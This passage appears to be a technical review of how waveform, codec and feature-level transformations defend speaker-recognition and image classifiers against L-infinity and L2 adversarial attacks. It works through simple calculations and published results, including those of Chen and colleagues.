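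Weak attacks can also widen the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. In the network-traffic experiments, accuracy under attack was 16 to 32 percentage points higher than certified accuracy, which the paper attributes to cautious statistical estimates of the vote. But the experiments used transfer attacks, built on a different model, and stronger attacks might have narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy under attack.

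## What waveform and feature transformations do to a perturbation

Most input transformations are simple enough that we can calculate their effect on a perturbation of a given size and shape. These calculations use simplified signals, so they can suggest why a defence works better in one norm, but only experiments can confirm the explanation. Audio samples normally run from −1 to 1, and Chen and colleagues limited their L-infinity attacks on speaker recognition to 0.002 on that scale.

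### Rounding

Quantisation rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a step size $q$. In silence every sample is 0, so any change smaller than $q/2$ rounds back to 0. With $q = 0.02$, quantisation removes a perturbation of 0.002 on each of 16,000 silent samples, which has an L2 norm of 0.253. If an attacker spreads the same energy evenly over 100 samples, each changes by 0.0253, which rounds to 0.02, so most of the perturbation remains after quantisation.

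Louder speech is different, because its samples fall anywhere between one rounding threshold and the next. If they are spread evenly, a change $\delta$ smaller than $q$ pushes a sample across a threshold with probability $|\delta|/q$, and the output then jumps by a full $q$. The average size of the change in the output is

$$\frac{|\delta|}{q} \cdot q = |\delta|,$$

exactly what it was before rounding. With the same numbers, 10% of the samples jump by 0.02 and the rest stay put. Suppose a classifier simply adds up all 16,000 samples. A perturbation of +0.002 per sample moves the sum by 32 without rounding, and by 32 give or take 0.8 with it. So rounding protects quiet passages and does little for loud ones.

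Chen and colleagues chose a step of 512, apparently in 16-bit audio units, which is about 0.0156 on the scale from −1 to 1. With this step, a change of 0.002 would disappear in silent passages but would shift about 13% of evenly spread samples by a full step.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can look for samples that are already close to a threshold. This doesn't help an L-infinity attacker against the classifier that adds up its samples, because only samples within 0.002 of the next threshold can cross it, and the sum still moves by 32. An L2 attacker can leave samples far from a threshold unchanged and use the energy on the others. With an L2 budget of 0.253, the best attack pushes every sample within about 0.0062 of the next threshold just across it. This moves the sum by about 99, compared with 32 without rounding, so in this simple case rounding makes an adaptive L2 attacker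 about three times as effective.

### Black-and-white digits

Rounding with a step of 1 turns a greyscale image into black and white. Pixels below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1. This suits MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing* that a change of 0.30 does not change the rounded value of a pixel that starts below 0.20 or above 0.80.

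The effect of rounding each pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 depends strongly on the norm. An L-infinity attacker who changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 8.4, but rounding removes the change from every pixel that started near 0 or 1. An L2 attacker with a budget of only 2 can raise 16 black pixels to 0.5, and rounding then turns them white.

MNIST networks trained against L-infinity attacks learn to threshold pixel values at about 0.3 and 0.7, which stops working once the budget exceeds 0.3. A black-and-white filter with a single cutoff at 0.5 tolerates larger perturbations. Using attackers who did not know about the filter, Xu and colleagues measured accuracy at a budget of 0.4. An adversarially trained network scored 14.8%, an ordinary network behind the filter scored 87.6%, and the two defences combined scored 94.2%.

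Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attacker that knowledge. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an undefended network's accuracy was 0%. The same network behind the filter scored 75.4%, down from 98.8% on clean images. At this budget, the attack can change the filtered colour only of pixels with original values between 0.2 and 0.8, so the grey edges of the pen strokes must account for the 23-point drop.

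Thresholds slow down gradient-based L2 attacks without stopping them. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) gives the example of attacking the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues on an MNIST image of a zero. The best attack had an L2 norm of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and 2.1 after 10,000.

Xu and colleagues note that, with a cutoff at 0.5, an attacker can also set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which looks uniformly grey to people but becomes any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses after thresholding. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the opposite problem, in which some images that people would read as different digits become identical after thresholding, so the network has to give them the same label. The network is robust to L-infinity changes of up to about 0.5, which is too much robustness for MNIST.

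Rounding works against L-infinity perturbations when pixel values form tight, well-separated clusters. Chen, Wu and colleagues model this with levels at least $\Gamma$ apart and pixels that stay within $\Gamma/8$ of their own level. If the defender rounds to those levels, a change smaller than $3\Gamma/8$ cannot move a pixel to a different level. Photographs have no such clusters, so widely spaced levels destroy detail, while closely spaced ones leave many pixels near a rounding threshold.

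### Noise, smoothing and filtering

Adding noise doesn't remove the perturbation, so a linear classifier's score fluctuates around the same shifted value. Noise can help a neural network, whose decision regions are irregular, if the adversarial example lies in a small pocket of the wrong class. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar idea to detect attacks on speech recognition. Transforming the input can swamp the carefully chosen perturbation, while predictions on clean inputs usually stay the same under small disturbances.

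The worst-case protection that Cohen and colleagues proved for Gaussian noise depends only on the perturbation's L2 norm. So if an L-infinity attack and an L2 attack have equal energy, there is no obvious reason for noise on the waveform to work better against the L-infinity attack. If it does, the cause is probably in the feature extraction that follows.

Mean smoothing replaces each sample with the average of the samples around it. Chen and colleagues used a window of 17 samples. In silence, this turns a single spike into 17 bumps, each a seventeenth of its height, and the L2 norm falls by a factor of $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.1$. The L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every sample by +0.002 or −0.002 at random falls by about the same factor. This is because smoothing multiplies each frequency by a fixed amount, and both perturbations have their energy spread evenly over all frequencies.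 The reduction depends on how fast a perturbation varies, so smoothing barely changes a slow drift but removes most of a perturbation that alternates from sample to sample.

The same goes for low-pass filters, such as Chen and colleagues' filter, which keeps frequencies up to 4,000 Hz and blocks those above 4,500 Hz. An ideal filter can't increase a perturbation's L2 norm, but it can increase the L-infinity norm enough to move the perturbation outside its original L-infinity ball. For example, a perturbation could be a 2,000 Hz square wave that switches between +0.002 and −0.002. The filter removes its upper component at 6,000 Hz and leaves a sinusoid. The L2 norm falls by 8%, but the largest change to any sample rises from 0.002 to about 0.0024.

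Median smoothing replaces each sample with the median of its neighbourhood, which was seven samples wide in Chen and colleagues' setup. This removes an isolated spike in silence, however tall it is. But if every sample is +0.002 or −0.002, every median is too, so the perturbation keeps all its energy. If the signs are random, the filter flips about 34% of them, which leaves 31% of the perturbation's effect on a linear classifier. Where the waveform rises or falls steadily by more than 0.004 per sample, the median is always the centre sample, so the filter changes neither the speech nor the perturbation.

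Rounding and median smoothing are both time-domain methods, but they have opposite effects where the audio is nearly silent. So the fact that L-infinity perturbations consist of many small changes can't fully explain why time-domain methods do well against L-infinity attacks.

### Evidence from images

Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of transformation on 100 images per dataset, using attacks built against the undefended networks. They reduced MNIST to black and white and CIFAR-10 to 16 levels per colour, and separately applied a 2×2-pixel median filter. The table gives the average size of each attack's perturbations and the accuracy with each defence. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) results are ranges because those attacks targeted two different wrong classes. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start.

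| Dataset | Attack | L-infinity size | L2 size | Accuracy, fewer levels | Accuracy, median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM (L-infinity) | 0.30 | 4.8 | 87% | 16% |
| MNIST | CW L-infinity | 0.25–0.28 | 4.1–4.6 | 100% | 55–70% |
| MNIST | CW L2 | 0.66–0.73 | 2.9–3.2 | 66–83% | 35–51% |
| MNIST | CW L0 | 1.00 | 4.5–5.1 | 0% | 36–39% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM (L-infinity) | 0.008 | 0.37 | 29% | 56% |
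| CIFAR-10 | CW L-infinity | 0.012–0.014 | 0.45–0.53 | 69–74% | 84–86% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW L2 | 0.034–0.042 | 0.29–0.36 | 84% | 83–87% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW L0 | 0.65–0.71 | 2.1–2.5 | 7–10% | 85–88% |

The black-and-white filter on MNIST behaves much as the calculation predicts. The L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack produces a perturbation with more energy than the L2 version does, but it changes each pixel by less than 0.5, and the filter removes the whole perturbation. The L0 version changes a few pixels by almost the full range, and the filter doesn't reverse any of those changes.

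On CIFAR-10 the order reverses, and rounding undoes L2 perturbations more often than L-infinity ones, even though the L2 perturbations have larger peaks. Colour values in photographs are spread out, so there is no range in which rounding reliably removes small changes, and the L2 perturbations are about a third smaller in L2 norm. Only the L0 attack, which makes very large changes to a few pixels, still defeats rounding but not the median filter. So the choice between L-infinity and L2 had no consistent effect on which transformation did better, even with the same research team and the same attack family.

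The results for BIM suggest that norm alone can't explain such differences. On CIFAR-10, BIM's perturbations are smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack in both norms, yet rounding undoes far fewer of them (accuracy is 29% for BIM and about 70% for Carlini-Wagner). One likely reason is that BIM, like PGD, doesn't stop once it has fooled the network. This isn't certain, because the networks were about equally confident in the wrong answer under both attacks (95% and 98% on average). BIM also accepted any wrong class, while the Carlini-Wagner attacks aimed for a particular one.

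*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) makes the same point about attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation. These attacks are considered strong because they change the input so little, which is also partly why a simple median filter is so effective against them.

Attackers who knew about these defences got past them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked each one with an L2 attack that minimises distance. They succeeded on nearly every image in every configuration, so the useful figure is how far they had to move the image:

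| Dataset | Defence | Average L2 distance | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Black and white | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 3×3 median filter | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 5×5 median filter | 0.61 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per colour | 0.945 | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median filter | 0.205 | 0.214 |

Median filters gave no protection, and the largest one made the attack easier. Rounding seems to have helped, but these distances are upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that works, and the attack on rounding was crude. He and colleagues ran the usual search from many random starting points and checked along the way whether the rounded image fooled the network. They did not look for pixels close to a threshold, which should need the least change to round differently.

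Chen, Wu and colleagues used a better method, computing gradients through a smooth approximation of rounding. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, rounding to eight levels per colour raised accuracy from 4.2% to only 9.1%. When they instead used 300 colours picked from the most common ones in the training images, accuracy was 7.6%. Neither team attacked the same defended network in both norms, so their results don't allow a direct comparison of rounding against adaptive L-infinity and L2 attackers.

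### From waveform to features

Speaker-recognition systems compute frequencies from the waveform, and this changes which perturbations count as large. The orthonormal Fourier transform of $d$ samples is

$$\hat{x}_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/d}.$$

The unitary discrete Fourier transform is a kind of rotation, so it preserves the L2 norm of any perturbation, but it can change the L-infinity norm. A sinusoid of amplitude $a$ that completes a whole number of cycles in $d$ samples has just two nonzero coefficients (one for its frequency and one for the mirror image), each of size $a\sqrt{d}/2$. With an amplitude of 0.002 and 16,000 samples, each coefficient is about 0.126, or 63 times the largest change to any sample. The L2 norm is 0.179 before and after the transform.

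A single spike of height 0.179 has the same L2 norm as the sinusoid, but its energy is spread over all 16,000 Fourier coefficients, each with magnitude 0.0014. Rounding the samples to multiples of 0.02 removes the sinusoid and keeps the spike, while rounding the Fourier coefficients to the same multiples does the opposite. The shape of perturbation that a defence removes best therefore depends on where in the pipeline the defence acts.

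Real systems split the recording into short frames and transform each one separately. The frames are typically 25 milliseconds long, or 400 samples, and start every 10 milliseconds. A spike affects all frequencies in only two or three frames, while a steady tone affects a narrow range of frequencies in about 100 frames per second. The tone's coefficient within a frame is about 0.02, compared with 0.126 when the whole recording is transformed at once. Systems usually also fade out each frame's edges to avoid artefacts, which reduces the coefficient further.

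Mel pooling then adds up the energy of neighbouring frequencies. It discards the exact frequency within a band and the timing within a frame, so very different waveform changes can produce the same change in the features.

The logarithm probably matters most, because it amplifies a perturbation much more in quiet frames than in loud ones. For example, a perturbation might have a root-mean-square (RMS) size of 0.002 in some band and be uncorrelated with the recording. In a quiet frame with a background RMS of 0.0002, it multiplies the energy by 101 and raises the energy's natural logarithm by 4.6. In a loud frame with a speech RMS of 0.1, it raises the logarithm by only 0.0004. Even if it were exactly in phase with the speech, the rise would be only 0.04. Because of this kind of amplification, Chen and colleagues did not simply apply the time-domain methods to features.

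An L-infinity attacker who uses the full budget everywhere therefore changes the features mostly in quiet frames. Rounding with $q = 0.02$ removes the perturbation from those frames, and added noise removes nearly all of its effect on their features. Chen and colleagues set the noise 16 dB below the speech, which means noise of about 0.01 for a recording with an RMS level of 0.063. With this noise in the quiet frame, the perturbation adds only 4% to the energy, so the log energy rises by 0.04 instead of 4.6. Both methods also wipe out any quiet speech.

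How much this matters depends on the system. Dropping the frames without speech removes the quietest ones, but Chen and colleagues' pipeline drops them only after normalisation, so silent frames can still affect the mean and variance used to normalise the others.

Defences can also convert a signal to features and rebuild it from them. Hussain and colleagues found that rebuilding speech from its mel spectrogram resisted adaptive attacks better than simple compression and filtering did. The diffusion purifiers in later audio work also rebuild the signal instead of filtering it.

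### Averaging similar frames

The feature-level defence of Chen and colleagues is called feature compression, or FeCo. It starts from $N$ frames $a_1, \ldots, a_N$, each a list of feature values, and a ratio $r$ between 0 and 1. It divides the frames into $K = \lceil rN \rceil$ groups $C_1, \ldots, C_K$ of similar frames and replaces each group with its average:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|} \sum_{i \in C_j} a_i.$$

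The classifier receives only the $K$ averages. FeCo forms the groups with k-means clustering, which picks $K$ frames at random as starting centres. It then assigns every frame to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its frames, and repeats these two steps. Because the starting centres are random, the same recording can produce different groups each time. A variant called warped k-means also uses the order of the frames.

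Chen and colleagues chose a ratio of 0.2 for the original features and ordinary k-means. One second of speech has about 100 frames, so FeCo reduces it to 20 averages of about five frames each.

Suppose the perturbation changes the features of frame $i$ by $e_i$ without affecting the grouping. The group's average then changes by the average of the $e_i$. Averaging five frames leaves a change they all share unchanged, shrinks independent zero-mean changes by a factor of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, and shrinks a change to a single frame by a factor of five.

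The logarithm further increases the effect of changes shared across frames relative to changes concentrated in one. For five quiet frames from the earlier example, a perturbation of 0.002 in every frame raises the average log energy by 4.6. Putting the same total energy into one frame raises that frame's log energy by 6.2, but the group's average by only 1.2. FeCo would therefore be expected to preserve an L-infinity perturbation that raises the level of every quiet frame, and to dilute an L2 perturbation concentrated in a few.

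However, a large change can make a frame so unusual that k-means puts it in its own group. The frame then makes up one row in 20 instead of one in 100, which could increase its influence. An adaptive L2 attacker could also spread the energy over similar frames, which the L2 norm allows. Any advantage FeCo has against L2 attacks is therefore more likely to appear in non-adaptive tests.

### Possible reasons for the difference between norms

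These calculations suggest several compatible hypotheses about why time-domain methods might do best against L-infinity attacks and feature-level methods against L2 attacks.

The simplest explanation is that L-infinity perturbations consist of many small changes, which rounding removes. If that is right, rounding should undo more L-infinity than L2 perturbations when both have the same SNR and the classifier is equally confident in the wrong speaker. Even if this holds for rounding, it can't explain a general advantage of time-domain methods, because median smoothing should undo more L2 than L-infinity perturbations.

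A better explanation may be that L-infinity attacks depend largely on changes to quiet frames, where rounding and added noise both cancel the attack's effect on the logarithm. One could test this by preventing the attacker from changing quiet frames. If L-infinity attacks still succeed as often, and rounding and noise still undo them as often, quiet frames are not the reason.

For feature-level methods, the explanation may be that L2 attacks change similar frames in different ways, so the changes cancel when FeCo averages them. This is easy to check by measuring how the features change within each of FeCo's groups. The explanation is wrong if L2 attacks change the frames in a group as uniformly as L-infinity attacks do.

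The norm may also have little to do with why feature-level methods do better under CW2. If almost any transformation can undo low-confidence CW2 examples, a defence's accuracy on them depends mainly on how much it damages clean recordings, and feature-level methods could lead just because they do less damage than rounding or noise. Raising the confidence parameter until the CW2 examples match the PGD examples in both SNR and confidence would test this. If the feature-level methods still lead, perturbation size, attack confidence and clean accuracy are not enough to explain why.

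## The speaker-recognition study of 22 transformations

Chen and colleagues concluded that the best kind of defence for a speaker-recognition system often depends on the norm of the attack. They ran their L2 attack at six confidence settings. At the lowest it barely fools the system, and at the highest its perturbations are about as large as PGD's. Readers can therefore use their figures to check how much of the pattern is due to the norm.

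### The system and the attacks

The first experiment used ivector-PLDA, a pre-trained system from the open-source toolkit Kaldi. It represents each recording as a vector and scores how well that vector matches each known speaker. Chen and colleagues enrolled five men and five women from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech, using ten recordings of each. They then tested the system on 1,000 other recordings, which lasted 4.3 seconds on average. With no attack and no defence, it identified the speaker correctly in 99.8% of them.

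The 22 transformations were four time-domain methods, three frequency-domain methods (two filters and down-sampling), seven speech codecs and eight versions of FeCo. FeCo uses clustering to group similar frames and then averages them, and the eight versions come from applying two clustering methods at each of four feature stages. The FeCo results below use ordinary k-means clustering on either the original features or the delta features, which also include each feature's rate of change.

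The study also used 22 attacks, counting each setting separately. Most had an L-infinity budget of 0.002. These were FGSM, PGD with 10 to 100 steps, a version of PGD that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss, and the black-box attacks FAKEBOB and SirenAttack. FAKEBOB estimates the gradient from the system's scores on noisy copies of the recording. SirenAttack moves a swarm of candidate perturbations towards the best ones found so far. Both black-box attacks stop as soon as they succeed.

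CW2 was the only L2 attack, and was run with the confidence parameter κ set to 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50. The remaining attack, Kenansville, removes parts of the signal and has no norm budget. An attack succeeded if the system chose any wrong speaker, and in the first experiment none of the attacks were adapted to the defence.

### Accuracy in the two norms

The study's first finding is that time-domain methods are "often more effective than others" against L-infinity attacks, and feature-level methods against L2 attacks. The table gives accuracy on clean recordings, under 50-step PGD, and under CW2 at its lowest and highest confidence.

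| Defence | Type | Clean | PGD | CW2, κ = 0 | CW2, κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation | Time-domain | 86.8% | 59.8% | 86.8% | 49.9% |
| Added noise | Time-domain | 89.2% | 76.6% | 89.1% | 78.5% |
| Median smoothing | Time-domain | 83.9% | 18.3% | 77.1% | 26.9% |
| Mean smoothing | Time-domain | 98.1% | 0% | 96.8% | 0% |
| Opus | Codec | 88.6% | 17.1% | 84.0% | 31.5% |
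| AMR | Codec | 96.8% | 8.1% | 94.8% | 24.6% |
| FeCo, original features | Feature-level | 94.0% | 12.7% | 91.4% | 42.0% |
| FeCo, delta features | Feature-level | 99.4% | 0.3% | 97.1% | 14.7% |

The results for PGD and for CW2 at κ = 0 fit the finding. Under PGD, accuracy with added noise or quantisation is more than 40 points higher than with any other transformation. Under CW2 at κ = 0, FeCo on delta features gives the highest accuracy.

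Even so, not every time-domain method does well against PGD. Mean smoothing scored 0%. Median smoothing was about one point ahead of the Opus codec and six points ahead of FeCo on original features. According to the study's introduction, only two time-domain methods have an advantage against L-infinity attacks.

Chen and colleagues also score each method by the harmonic mean of its clean accuracy and its average accuracy over all 22 attacks. Added noise scored highest at 84.5%, followed by quantisation at 76.0%. FeCo on original features scored highest among the feature-level methods, at 58.0%.

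### What the low-confidence attack measures

The CW2 examples at κ = 0 had an average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 53.0 dB, compared with 31.3 dB for 50-step PGD, so their perturbations were about a twelfth as large in L2. They also fooled the system only narrowly, with the wrong speaker's score exceeding the correct speaker's by an average of 1.1, compared with 62.2 under PGD.

These perturbations are so small that saving the file may undo some of them. Chen and colleagues saved every adversarial recording in 16-bit form before testing it, which rounds each sample to a whole step on the 16-bit scale. FGSM changes every sample by 0.002 and had an SNR of 28.5 dB, which implies that a perturbation at 53.0 dB has a root-mean-square size of about 0.00012, or four steps. The rounding is probably why the undefended system still recognised 6.5% of the speakers.

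Nearly any disturbance has the same effect, since the defences were about as accurate at κ = 0 as on clean recordings. Quantisation scored 86.8% on both, and added noise scored 89.1% at κ = 0 and 89.2% on clean recordings. FeCo lost a little more, 2.6 points on original features and 2.3 on delta features. FeCo is therefore more accurate at κ = 0 only because it reduces accuracy on clean recordings less.

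A high score against CW2 at κ = 0 is little evidence that a defence will work against other attacks. Mean smoothing scored 96.8% there, within half a point of FeCo on delta features, but failed on every recording under PGD and under CW2 at κ = 50. Chen and colleagues describe mean smoothing, a low-pass filter and the variable-bit-rate versions of AAC and MP3 as completely ineffective against high-confidence attacks, although all four scored at least 84% at κ = 0.

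The way they tuned the defences also put quantisation and added noise at a disadvantage against the κ = 0 attack. They chose each method's settings by its combined score under FGSM, an L-infinity attack with much larger perturbations. For quantisation, they chose a step of 512 over 128 and 256. A step of 128 is still about 30 times the typical size of a κ = 0 perturbation, so it would probably have disrupted the attack while doing less damage to clean speech. With settings tuned for the κ = 0 attack, the time-domain methods might well have matched FeCo.

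### Weak attacks in the L-infinity norm

If FeCo does well at κ = 0 because the attack is weak, it should also do well against weak L-infinity attacks. FAKEBOB and SirenAttack are suitable tests, because their perturbations are about as large as PGD's but they raise the wrong speaker's score only slightly above the correct speaker's. The next table lists attacks by the average size of this difference, labelled "lead".

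| Attack | Norm | SNR | Lead | Added noise | FeCo, delta features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SirenAttack | L-infinity | 31.0 dB | 0.1 | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| FAKEBOB | L-infinity | 31.4 dB | 0.1 | 95.4% | 85.6% |
| CW2, κ = 0 | L2 | 53.0 dB | 1.1 | 89.1% | 97.1% |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 28.5 dB | 1.7 | 82.9% | 70.5% |
| CW2, κ = 20 | L2 | 42.1 dB | 21.3 | 88.9% | 62.8% |
| CW2, κ = 50 | L2 | 30.4 dB | 51.4 | 78.5% | 14.7% |
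| PGD, 50 steps | L-infinity | 31.3 dB | 62.2 | 76.6% | 0.3% |

FeCo on delta features scored 0.3% under PGD and 94.4% under SirenAttack, although the two attacks used the same norm and budget and had nearly the same SNR. Most of FeCo's improvement from PGD to CW2 at κ = 0 can therefore occur without a change of norm. FeCo also did slightly better than added noise under SirenAttack, the opposite of what we would expect from the first finding for an L-infinity attack.

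The ranking also reverses within L2 as κ increases. FeCo on delta features was eight points ahead of added noise at κ = 0, two points behind at κ = 10 and 26 points behind at κ = 20. Added noise stayed at about 89% throughout. The noise is 16 dB below the speech, so its L2 norm is about 70 times that of a κ = 0 perturbation and five times that of a κ = 50 perturbation.

The lead does not fully explain the results. FeCo did worse under FGSM than under CW2 at κ = 0, although the leads were similar, and FGSM's perturbations were much larger. The black-box attacks are also less precise than PGD, so some of their perturbation may have done little to mislead the system. The undefended system was still nearly 20% accurate under these attacks, so a small part of each defence's score comes from attacks that failed even without a defence.

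Added noise and quantisation both scored higher under FAKEBOB than on clean recordings. Quantisation scored 91.3% under attack and 86.8% without one. An attack should not make speakers easier to recognise, and the cause is unclear. This result is a reason to treat differences of a few points between methods with caution.

Chen and colleagues also conclude from the same attacks that larger distortion does not necessarily make a defence less effective. FGSM, FAKEBOB and SirenAttack distort the audio about as much as PGD or more, but their examples stay close to the decision boundary, and nearly all the transformations work better against them than against PGD.

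### CW2 and PGD at equal energy

At κ = 50, the CW2 perturbations had an SNR of 30.4 dB, so their L2 norm was about a tenth larger than that of the PGD perturbations. This similarity in size makes it the study's fairest comparison of the two norms. Added noise and quantisation, the two time-domain methods that did best against PGD, scored 78.5% and 49.9% against this CW2 attack. Both beat FeCo, which scored 42.0% on original features and 14.7% on delta features.

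But quantisation's lead over FeCo on original features fell from 47 points under PGD to 8 under CW2, because FeCo gained 29 points and quantisation lost 10. The score for added noise changed by only two points.

Some of these changes could be due to variation between runs of the same attack. An appendix to the study allows a rough check, because it repeats PGD with several step sizes and one combination, 50 steps of a fifth of the budget each, matches the settings of the main test. In the second run, accuracy was 81.9% for added noise (5.3 points higher than in the first), 63.7% for quantisation (3.9 higher) and 17.3% for FeCo on original features (4.6 higher). FeCo's gain under CW2 is far larger than these differences between runs, and quantisation's loss is about twice as large. The two-point change for added noise is well within the variation between runs.

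Attack confidence does not obviously explain FeCo's gain. CW2 at κ = 50 gave the wrong speaker an average lead of 51.4, compared with 45.9 for PGD with 10 steps, 54.5 with 20 steps and 62.2 with 50. FeCo on original features scored 42.0% against CW2 but only 16.3% against 10-step PGD and 13.8% against 20-step PGD, even though CW2's lead fell between theirs.

The Carlini-Wagner loss cannot explain it either, because one of the L-infinity attacks used that loss with PGD's steps. FeCo on original features scored 10.7% against the 50-step version of this attack, slightly less than against ordinary PGD.

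The size of PGD's steps matters more. Chen and colleagues also ran PGD with 100 steps of a hundredth of the budget each, which is probably a weaker attack, because no sample can move further than the budget from its random starting point. FeCo scored 38.2% on original features and 13.5% on delta features, almost as much as under CW2 at κ = 50. So changing the step size within L-infinity can raise FeCo's accuracy almost as much as changing the norm did. But it also raised accuracy to 81.2% with quantisation and 92.6% with added noise, so both defences stayed more than 40 points ahead of FeCo. Only the change to L2 brought FeCo within eight points of quantisation.

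These results agree with the calculations for simple signals. At similar energy, quantisation did better against the L-infinity attack, added noise did about equally well under both norms, and median smoothing did somewhat better under CW2 (26.9%) than under PGD (18.3%). FeCo's gain is also consistent with its averaging partly cancelling L2 perturbations.

Opus and AMR also gained, although neither is a feature-level method like FeCo. Opus went from 17.1% to 31.5% and AMR from 8.1% to 24.6%. CW2 examples may be easier to undo than PGD examples for most defences, though not for quantisation.

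The SNRs of PGD and CW2 also match only on average, so the two attacks can affect individual recordings quite differently. PGD's fixed budget disturbs quiet recordings more relative to their volume, while CW2 uses as much energy as it takes to push each recording to about the same lead. The study doesn't report peak values for the CW2 perturbations, so we can't tell how unevenly they spread their energy.

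The best-supported part of the first finding is that added noise and quantisation work best against strong L-infinity attacks. The other part, that FeCo works best against L2 attacks, holds only when those attacks are weak, and FeCo leads there because it preserves clean speech better. At similar perturbation energy, moving from L-infinity to L2 still helped FeCo and hurt quantisation, but it did not change which of them was ahead. This evidence comes from one system and one L2 attack.

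A cleaner test would run PGD in both norms and set the L2 limit for each recording to the L2 norm of that recording's L-infinity perturbation. Chen and colleagues released their code as SpeakerGuard, which includes the speaker-recognition systems, the transformations and the PGD attack, so this test should not be hard to run.

### Attackers who know about the transformation

In a second experiment on the same system, the attackers knew which transformation was in use. They computed gradients directly through smoothing and filtering, used BPDA with the identity function for quantisation and the codecs, and averaged over many draws (EOT) for added noise and FeCo.

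Quantisation became less effective against both white-box and black-box attacks. Added noise and FeCo also became less effective against white-box attackers who averaged over the randomness or raised κ. The first finding therefore applies to attackers who are unaware of the defence. Chen and colleagues say the earlier speech study by Joshi's group made added noise look like a stronger defence than it is, because the study did not properly account for the noise's randomness.

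Codecs with a constant bit rate were more robust, as the CW2 results show. CW2 has no perturbation budget, so the SNR is more informative here than the accuracy. At κ = 0, the adaptive attack had an SNR of 32.7 dB against constant-rate AAC and 34.7 dB against constant-rate MP3, compared with 53.0 dB when the attacker ignored the defence. The adaptive perturbations were therefore about ten times as large in L2 for AAC and eight times as large for MP3.

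The variable-rate versions of the same two codecs gave much less protection. The adaptive attack cut accuracy by 70.1% for AAC and 59.8% for MP3, while SNR fell by no more than 4.1 dB. Variable-rate codecs change the audio less, so an attacker can assume they leave it unchanged and still get a good gradient. Constant-rate codecs change the audio more and can shift it slightly in time, which makes a gradient based on that assumption misleading.

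The constant-rate codecs may therefore have done well because the attack was poor. Chen and colleagues suggest improving the attack by aligning the original and compressed audio in time before computing the gradient, or by using a more accurate substitute for the codec. In the black-box tests, which don't require a gradient through the codec, adaptive FAKEBOB reduced accuracy by 53.3% with constant-rate AAC and by 16.9% with constant-rate MP3. The variable-rate codecs resisted the adaptive black-box attacks better, probably because changes in bit rate make the system's scores jump, which misleads attackers who estimate gradients from those scores.

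The randomness of added noise and FeCo also interfered with the black-box attacks. If the same recording gets a different score each time, FAKEBOB can't estimate a reliable gradient and SirenAttack can't reliably identify its best candidate. Both defences stayed effective against these attacks, even when the attacker knew about the defence.

Whether an adaptive attack looks stronger than a non-adaptive one can depend on the perturbation budget. With the usual L-infinity budget of 0.002, adaptive SirenAttack was no better than the non-adaptive version against mean smoothing, down-sampling, and the band-pass and low-pass filters. When Chen and colleagues raised the budget to 0.02, switching from the non-adaptive to the adaptive attack reduced accuracy from 42.9% to 0% with mean smoothing, from 53.3% to 0% with down-sampling, from 48.0% to 16.3% with the band-pass filter, and from 58.0% to 42.0%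 with the low-pass filter.

The researchers also designed an attack specifically for FeCo. It repeats each frame of an adversarial recording about five times in the hope that FeCo will group the copies and average them back into the original frames. FeCo recovered almost the same frames but in a different order. It picks its starting centres at random, and one second of speech allows more than $10^{107}$ choices, so guessing the right one is hopeless. Averaging over many random draws of the centres worked better than repeating frames and distorted the speech less.

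### Adversarial training on a second system

Chen and colleagues could not use adversarial training on ivector-PLDA, because its training does not use speaker labels. They switched to AudioNet, a convolutional network. They trained it on 25,652 LibriSpeech recordings to recognise 251 speakers and tested it on another 2,887 recordings. For adversarial training they used 10-step PGD in L-infinity, either alone or with a transformation built into the network.

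The attackers knew about every defence in this experiment. In the following table, the last column is the SNR of the CW2 perturbations.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | CW2, κ = 1 | SNR under CW2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 55.9 dB |
| Adversarial | 95.7% | 53.8% | 0% | 37.0 dB |
| Adversarial, median smoothing | 92.8% | 44.1% | 0% | 37.9 dB |
| Adversarial, added noise | 95.6% | 59.2% | 9.3% | 36.2 dB |
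| Adversarial, quantisation | 95.7% | 64.1% | 0.7% | 46.6 dB |
| Adversarial, FeCo | 97.8% | 85.5% | 96.0% | 29.9 dB |

After adversarial training alone, accuracy was 53.8% under PGD and 0% under CW2. But to succeed, CW2 needed perturbations with an average L2 norm nearly nine times as large as before (the SNR fell by 18.9 dB). L-infinity training therefore provided some L2 robustness, as it does for image classifiers. Chen and colleagues did not train a network against L2 attacks, so their results don't show how much more robustness L2 training would have provided.

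Adding quantisation to adversarial training helped against the L-infinity attack but hurt against the L2 attack. Accuracy under PGD rose by 10 points, but CW2 succeeded on almost every recording with perturbations about a third as large as without quantisation, at an SNR of 46.6 dB. The simple calculation for rounding predicted roughly this result for an adaptive L2 attacker.

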